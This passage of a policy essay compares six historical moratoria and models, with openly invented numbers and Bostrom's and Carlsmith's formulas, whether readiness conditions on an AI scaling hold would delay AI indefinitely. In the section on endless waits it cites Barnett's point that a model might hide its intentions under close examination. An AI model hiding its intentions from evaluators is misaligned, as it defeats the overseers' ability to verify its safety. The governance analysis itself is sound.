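Germany's nuclear phase-out is a better example of the pattern that worries Barnett, that temporary stops can become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government shut its oldest reactors for what was meant to be a three-month safety review. Within months parliament voted to phase out nuclear power, and the last reactors closed in 2023. But Barnett sorts moratoria into two groups mostly by how they turned out, and anyone designing a hold needs to know why the outcomes differed.

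### What separates the short ones from the long ones

| Case | Who had to meet the condition | Deadline | Pressure to go ahead | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists and NIH | A meeting early in 1975, which took place | Strong, from most of the field | 7 months for most work; 23 to the guidelines |
| Gain-of-function funding (2014) | Federal advisers and officials | Under a year, missed | Moderate, with support from NIH | 38 months |
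| California nuclear plants | The federal government | None | Weak for most of the period | 50 years so far |
| Commercial whaling | Scientists, then three-quarters of the voting members | A review by 1990 | Strong, but in only a few countries | About 40 years so far |
| Heritable genome editing | Nobody in particular | None | Weak | 11 years so far |
| Joining the euro | The Treasury, which was also the judge | None that forced a decision | Strong but divided | 22 years, until Britain left the EU |

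Making a condition narrow and measurable seems to matter less than one might expect. The recombinant DNA condition was vague, yet it led to the quickest resumption. The whaling procedure was the most exact, but the commission declined to act on it. California's condition is narrow and easy to check, but it is still in place decades later. Even when people can measure whether they have met a condition, they may not try to meet it or accept the result.

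Making a body responsible for meeting a condition helps if that body also loses something by failing. Biologists could not do the experiments they cared about until they had worked out how to contain them. Berg and colleagues had asked at the outset for an NIH committee and an international meeting, and they got both. In California, the federal officials who had to find a site for the nuclear waste lost nothing when reactors in the state went unbuilt. Genome editing had several committees, but none was responsible for establishing whether there was a consensus.

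The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected to NIH regulating research that it also funded, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Congress considered at least 12 bills on the subject and passed none, so the people who wanted to resume the research largely wrote their own rules. This turned out well because the experiments proved much safer than many had feared. If they had been as dangerous as the worst predictions, letting those people write the rules might now look reckless.

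Deadlines had mixed effects. The 1975 meeting gave scientists a date to work towards. The government missed both its gain-of-function deadlines without consequence. The whaling commission only had to consider a change by 1990. Finke warns that interest groups can organise around the end of a fixed period, and in Germany this helped the opponents of nuclear power. A deadline therefore needs a rule for what happens if people miss it, and none of the six cases had a rule that lifted the restriction automatically.

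How strongly people wanted to go ahead probably explains much of how these moratoria turned out. Recombinant DNA research resumed quickly because interest in it was strong, while California's bar has stayed because interest in lifting it was weak. But Norway, Iceland and Japan wanted to hunt whales badly enough to do it against the commission's wishes, and the moratorium still stayed in force for most other countries. The voting rule mattered at least as much as the three countries' desire to hunt.

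### Did people use the time?

Biologists made the best use of a conditional moratorium when they paused some recombinant DNA research. The Asilomar meeting produced a plan to develop weakened bacteria that would be unlikely to survive outside the lab, and NIH approved the first strain for experiments requiring stricter containment late in 1976. Researchers could do safer work in the meantime. This resembles a relaxation condition, because each kind of experiment waited for the protection it needed rather than for the whole field to be ready. Even so, NIH issued its guidelines for the research more than a year before it finished a full statement of their environmental impact.

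The gain-of-function pause produced a large study of risks and benefits, two public meetings at the National Academies, and a new review process. These were useful, but they did more to help officials choose projects than to prepare the country for an accident. The meetings themselves did not make the American public any safer from an escaped virus.

Some of the longest waits also involved serious work. Whaling scientists spent years on their procedure, and American engineers studied Yucca Mountain for decades. In Britain, the Treasury's 2003 assessment came with plans to reform housing and mortgages, because these made the country unusually sensitive to changes in interest rates. Preparation therefore doesn't always lead to resumption, and an activity can also resume with much of the preparation unfinished.

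How long a moratorium lasts is also a poor measure of its success. Several humpback whale populations have recovered strongly since commercial hunting stopped, so a supporter of the whaling moratorium would count its length as an achievement. Whether a long wait is a failure depends on what people lost by waiting and what harm they avoided.

### How far the comparison goes

The six cases are few, famous and chosen by hand. The four features (a narrow condition, a responsible body, a deadline and strong interests) can each be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations, and six cases can cover at most six of them. The features also tend to occur together, because people who badly want to resume are more likely to set up a committee and give it a deadline. Nobody can tell from these cases which feature caused a moratorium to end, or whether a different selection would suggest the opposite.

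None of the cases had commercial and military stakes like those of AI. Genentech, the first major company built on recombinant DNA, was two months old when the 1976 guidelines came out. NIH could enforce its rules mainly by threatening to withhold grants, which would not work on an AI company with private investors. Biologists' laboratories also changed little during the two-year wait, whereas an AI company might end a hold of that length with many times more chips than it had at the start.

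The stakes also affect how much anyone can trust a report of full compliance. The National Library of Medicine describes the recombinant DNA moratorium as "universally observed". Yet in the same period the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret network of laboratories that would use genetic engineering to develop biological weapons. It is unclear whether its scientists did any of the deferred experiments before 1976, and Western biologists had no way to check.

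## Would readiness conditions delay AI indefinitely?

California's nuclear moratorium and the ban on commercial whaling have lasted for decades, and critics expect a similar delay if AI scaling has to wait until society is ready. A condition can be so vague that nobody can say when society has met it. More groups can add conditions of their own. And people can make a condition harder just as society is about to meet it.

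### How a wait becomes endless

In 2023, Barnett put the chance of an indefinite AI pause at 10 to 50 percent. He defined such a pause as legal restrictions that have no fixed end date and delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He expects governments to extend a temporary pause by default, because nobody knows how to prove that a new model is safe. A model might hide its intentions even under close examination. He doubts that companies could supply such proof within decades, or perhaps centuries, if it were required.

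Barnett was writing about safe models, but a "ready" society is an even vaguer standard. Someone who wants to keep waiting can always point to another hospital with old computers or another ministry short of engineers.

In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht explains how conditions could multiply, although he does not claim that the delay would be endless. He thinks an American pause could pass only with an alliance of people who worry about jobs, wealth, the environment and human extinction. Each group would want its own terms, and most have bigger lobbies than the people who worry about catastrophe. The data centre bill of March 2026 already combines such terms. According to its sponsors' summary, quoted by a reader of *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a country would need laws protecting workers and the environment as well as laws on AI safety to escape the bill's ban on chip exports, so a country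 with excellent AI safety laws but weak pollution laws might not qualify.

Readiness conditions can also keep shifting without anyone acting in bad faith. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares the problem to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps thinking "not today". Delay can continue even if nobody is inconsistent. If the people in charge are never very old or very ill, each generation of leaders may prefer to wait a few more decades. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he is more worried about an international body with broad discretion over timing. A treaty organisation that decided when the world was ready could easily be such a body.

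A hold could also continue because nobody can approve the next step. Within one country, a regulator can read a company's secrets and keep them from its competitors. Carlsmith doubts that this would work between rival countries. To get a new model approved, an American company might have to show its methods to an organisation with Chinese staff, and the US government would assume they would leak. Two governments that had agreed to a hold might never agree on who could approve new models.

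### Would the world stay stopped?

A long hold would be very hard to maintain, which is the best reply to the fear of a permanent one. Barnett himself thinks that sustaining a hold for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. Carlsmith expects that a large coalition could prevent the most dangerous development for at least a few years, but he doubts that it could do so for decades, because algorithms improve, governments change and secret projects are hard to find. A hold is therefore more likely to collapse before society has met the conditions than to become permanent.

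People may also want scaling to resume once they have good reason to trust the AIs, as a commenter on *Misaligned incentives in pause scenarios* expects. This is plausible for patients, investors and governments that want growth, but less so for people who expect to lose their jobs, however trustworthy the AIs are.

*AI pause the case for ASAP* argues that pausing now would greatly increase the chance of pausing again later. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, credits the case for pausing as soon as possible to the researcher Katja Grace. If she is right that one pause makes another more likely, governments have less reason to prolong the first. They could resume on weaker evidence because they could probably stop again.

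Restarting might also be difficult for financial reasons. In a comment on *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, Leicht doubts that the companies and investors behind today's AI boom would survive a pause, because the market depends on continual building. He expects that other people, knowing advanced AI was feasible, would try again, perhaps with methods designed to escape notice. He likes the present arrangement because hardware limits the speed of progress, several private companies lead, and democracies control most of the supply chain. He fears the next attempt would have none of these advantages.

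*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* replies that a pause is meant to buy time to improve the situation, so it is silly to model it as drawing a new hand of cards. That is a fair answer if people use the time, but it does not address the effect on investors. A capability hold would be easier on them than a ban on data centres, since companies could keep selling access to existing models. Lenders who financed new chips expecting much stronger models could still lose a lot of money. They would probably find a five-year hold easier to plan for than one with no end date, even if the open-ended hold turned out to be shorter.

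### Five conditions and a hold that may not last

An illustrative calculation with invented numbers helps to show which of these dangers matters most. Suppose that a hold ends when society has met five conditions, that people work on all five at once, and that each takes four years on average. Assume also that the conditions are independent, so progress on one doesn't change the odds of meeting the others. The waiting times are exponential, so the chance of meeting a condition in the next month is the same however long people have already waited.

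While k conditions remain, society meets the next one after 4/k years on average. The first takes 0.8 years, the second takes another year, and the total is

4/5 + 4/4 + 4/3 + 4/2 + 4/1 ≈ 9.1 years

The last condition alone accounts for four of those years.

Now suppose that the hold itself collapses after ten years on average, also with an exponential waiting time. While k conditions remain, society meets them at a rate of k/4 a year and the hold collapses at a rate of 1/10 a year. The chance that society meets another condition before the hold collapses is

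(k/4) / (k/4 + 1/10) = 5k / (5k + 2)

For a single condition this is 5/7, or 71 percent. With five, society has to beat the collapse five times in a row:

25/27 × 20/22 × 15/17 × 10/12 × 5/7 ≈ 44 percent

| Number of conditions | Average time to meet them all | Chance of meeting them all before the hold collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 years | 71% |
| 2 | 6.0 years | 60% |
| 3 | 7.3 years | 53% |
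| 5 | 9.1 years | 44% |
| 10 | 11.7 years | 34% |

If people can meet every condition and start on all of them at once, going from five conditions to ten adds less than three years, so a long list is less of a problem than it looks. If they have to meet each condition before starting on the next, five conditions take 20 years, and the chance of meeting them all before the hold collapses falls to 19 percent.

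Moving a condition does much more damage. Suppose that there is only one, and that each time society is about to meet it, officials make it harder with probability m, which starts another four-year wait. The average wait becomes

4 / (1 − m)

years. If officials do this half the time, the wait is eight years. If they do it nine times out of ten, it is 40 years, and the chance of finishing before a collapse is only 20 percent. A condition so vague that officials never declare it met is worse still, because then the hold can end only in a collapse or a decision to ignore the condition.

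In reality the conditions would not be independent. A competent government would probably make progress on several at once, and a good treaty could help with most of them. If society always met all five together, they would take four years on average and have a 71 percent chance of success, the same as a single condition. If they fell into three groups, and the conditions within each group were always met together, they would behave like three conditions. The conditions might also compete for the same money and engineers, which would make the wait longer. But if each condition still took four years on average, the worst possible pattern of dependence would give an average wait of 10.4 years and a 38 percent chance of success.

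These results also depend on the assumed risk of collapse. The ten-year average is close to the AI Futures Project's view that even a well-run complete pause would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. But the group also expects Plan A's deal to weaken over time, so a constant risk is probably the wrong model. If the yearly risk instead starts at zero and rises steadily, with the average time to collapse still ten years, the chance of success is 84 percent with one condition and 55 percent with five. Both figures are higher than before because the early years are safer. After about six and a half years, however, the yearly risk is higher than in the constant case, and it keeps rising. The last of five conditions is met, on average, in the tenth year. If Plan A's deal behaves like this, governments should finish the essential work early.

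Barnett points out that the build-up of computing power during a hold also makes resuming more frightening. Governments may respond by extending the hold, which makes the eventual jump in capability bigger.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Waiting would also lead to avoidable deaths if, as Bostrom thinks, superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. His calculations count only people alive now. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would reduce their death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, a rate that gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

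If the only choice is between building superintelligence now and never building it, and x is the chance that it kills everyone, then building it raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) · 1400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent, but that limit depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

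A hold is a choice about timing, so the version in which people can wait is more relevant. The risk starts at p₀ and safety research reduces it by a fraction g every year, which corresponds to a continuous rate r = −ln(1 − g). With m₀ = 1/40 as the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ = 1/1400 as the rate after it, the best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the number in the square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. The formula gives these waits:

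| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits are justified when the risk is high and safety research reduces it at a moderate speed. If research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, only a short wait is needed.

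The waits mostly stay short in the more elaborate versions of Bostrom's model. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens them, while expecting a much better life after superintelligence shortens them. Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up greatly once people have the finished system to study, then slow after they solve the easier problems. If so, the best plan is often to reach a finished system quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

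In another version, nobody knows the risk, and researchers run imperfect tests as they make the system safer. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This does better than choosing a date in advance, which supports setting conditions, although Bostrom's tests assess the AI system, not society. He adds that the tests are valuable only if decision-makers let the results change their plans.

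One of Bostrom's simplifications makes waiting look more harmful than it is. He assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, a year, but Carlsmith puts the actual figure at about 0.75 percent. Most people are young enough to have a low risk of dying in the next few years. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, using the actual death rate in the formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about 11 years. Accounting for the higher death rate as people alive today get older brings it closer to nine. Assuming a much better life after superintelligence would shorten it further. Bostrom's basic point still holds, but his preference for short waits is less well supported than the table suggests.

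The best length of time to wait also differs from person to person. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not live through a ten-year hold, while a healthy 20-year-old probably will. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since people who are sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, though he notes that his 2003 paper on them could in theory justify very long delays. Humanity's survival matters most for people not yet born. Ordinary deaths during a hold matter much less to them, but a nuclear war or engineered pandemic that ended civilisation would matter a great deal.

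Carlsmith estimates that risk, leaving AI aside, at about 0.1 percent a year. He estimates that waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of delay reduces the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future people are given. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for at least a few years.

A small change to Bostrom's model shows how much depends on this. Let b be the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation, and suppose that safe superintelligence would remove that danger. The chance of reaching a good future is highest with a wait of

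t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(b + r) / b]

If b is 0.1 percent, p₀ is 20 percent and the risk from AI falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 29 years. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, Bostrom's formula gave eight months. Neither figure is a recommended length for a hold. Safety research would probably not keep up that pace for 29 years, and a hold that lasts ten years on average has only about a one in 18 chance of reaching 29. The danger from other technologies might also rise during the wait. Better defences against pandemics would reduce b, which would make a longer wait safer.

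Even if future generations are counted, waiting eventually stops being justified. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would keep a restraint in place for a risk of 1 percent or less without asking how fast that risk is falling. Once another year of waiting reduces the risk by less than 0.1 percentage points, it does more harm than good. A sensible condition would therefore be met when more preparation would no longer reduce the risk by a worthwhile amount, even if some danger remained.

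The same test can apply to each readiness condition. In the five-condition illustration, the fifth adds 0.8 years to the wait. On Carlsmith's figures, it would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by roughly 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points to justify the delay. It also lowers the chance of meeting all the conditions before the hold collapses, from 48 to 44 percent, which may do more harm than the delay.

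### Four ways to limit the delay

Governments could give the hold a fixed term, relax it in steps, make only a few conditions essential, or set aside money for each condition. The table applies these designs to the same five conditions. Each condition still takes four years on average to meet, except in the last row.

| Design | Effect in the illustration | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term of five years, renewable | Ends after five years unless renewed; if the hold lasts that long, an 18% chance that society has met all five | Scaling may resume with important work unfinished |
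| Stepwise relaxation, one step for each condition met | Steps after about 0.8, 1.8, 3.1, 5.1 and 9.1 years | People may leave the hardest preparation until last |
| Two essential conditions, three advisory | Both met after six years on average; a 60% chance before a collapse | Governments may neglect the advisory ones |
| Funding that cuts each condition to three years | All met after about 6.9 years; a 53% chance before a collapse | Money does less for diplomacy than for equipment |

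A fixed term works even when people cannot agree on what "ready" means, and it forces governments to defend an extension in public. Carlsmith suggests sunset clauses, under which powers lapse unless governments renew them, partly to stop the institutions that run a hold from entrenching themselves. But a hold would still be indefinite if governments renewed it every time. If they never did, scaling would usually resume before society was fully ready.

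Relaxing the hold in steps provides some of AI's benefits sooner, and each step tests whether the preparations work. But if governments can meet the conditions in any order, they will meet the easiest ones first and may reach quite powerful models without, for example, any protection against a coup. Each step should therefore require defences against the risks it creates. Carlsmith would also let the standards change if unapproved projects were catching up. A strict standard makes little sense if the hold is about to fail anyway, though companies would have a reason to exaggerate how close their rivals were.

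Separating essential conditions from advisory ones directly addresses the problem of multiplying conditions, because groups could still add demands but those demands could not stop AI on their own. Choosing the essential conditions is hard. If they include only protections that guard against irreversible harm and would otherwise come too late, they exclude most of what Leicht's broad alliance might ask for, such as local control over new data centres.

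Funding can reduce delay by helping society meet the conditions sooner. In the illustration, cutting the time needed for each condition from four years to three helps about as much as dropping two of the five conditions. The money should be available from the first day, so that nobody can prolong the hold by withholding it. It should go mainly to whichever condition is furthest behind, because the hold can't end until the last one is met.

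None of these designs prevents officials from changing a condition. To prevent that, governments would have to write down the essential conditions before the hold began and make them hard to change, perhaps by requiring every member's consent to make one stricter. New dangers will appear, and governments must be able to respond to them, but whoever proposes a stricter condition should have to show what has changed. An independent panel should certify readiness. Its members should come from several countries, and none of them should stand to gain from the result.

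### Does Finke's timetable avoid the problem?

Finke would have a new organisation write the conditions during a five-year agreement, with up to two more years if the members could not agree on them. He would wait so that governments could learn from watching the hold in operation, including how it affected safety research. He borrows the idea from the ozone convention, which began with research rather than binding limits. AI moves much faster than ozone loss, so he would apply the restrictions from the start and delay only the conditions for lifting them.

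The timetable stops vague conditions from delaying AI indefinitely, because the hold lasts at most seven years even if the members cannot agree on what readiness means. It also gives some protection against conditions changing during the hold, since the organisation can only propose changes, which need the members' acceptance.

However, the timetable limits only how long members have to agree on conditions. If they do agree after five years, Finke sets no deadline for meeting the conditions, so the delay could again become indefinite. Suppose the members accept five conditions at that point and only then start work. In the illustration, society would meet them all after about 14 years on average, and would have a 27 percent chance of doing so before the hold collapsed. The number of conditions could also grow, because they must cover "catastrophic societal developments", a phrase broad enough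 to include unemployment, coups and much else.

An impatient member could still leave with four months' notice, but if the United States or China left, a race would probably follow.

Two changes would help. The members could agree on the essential conditions before the hold began and start work on them on the first day, leaving the organisation to refine the tests and suggest advisory conditions. The second phase could have its own five-year limit, after which the hold would end unless the members renewed it. If there were two essential conditions and the hold lasted, the chance of having met both would be 51 percent after five years and 84 percent after ten. In the remaining 16 percent of cases, governments would have to decide openly whether to extend the hold or go ahead unprepared.
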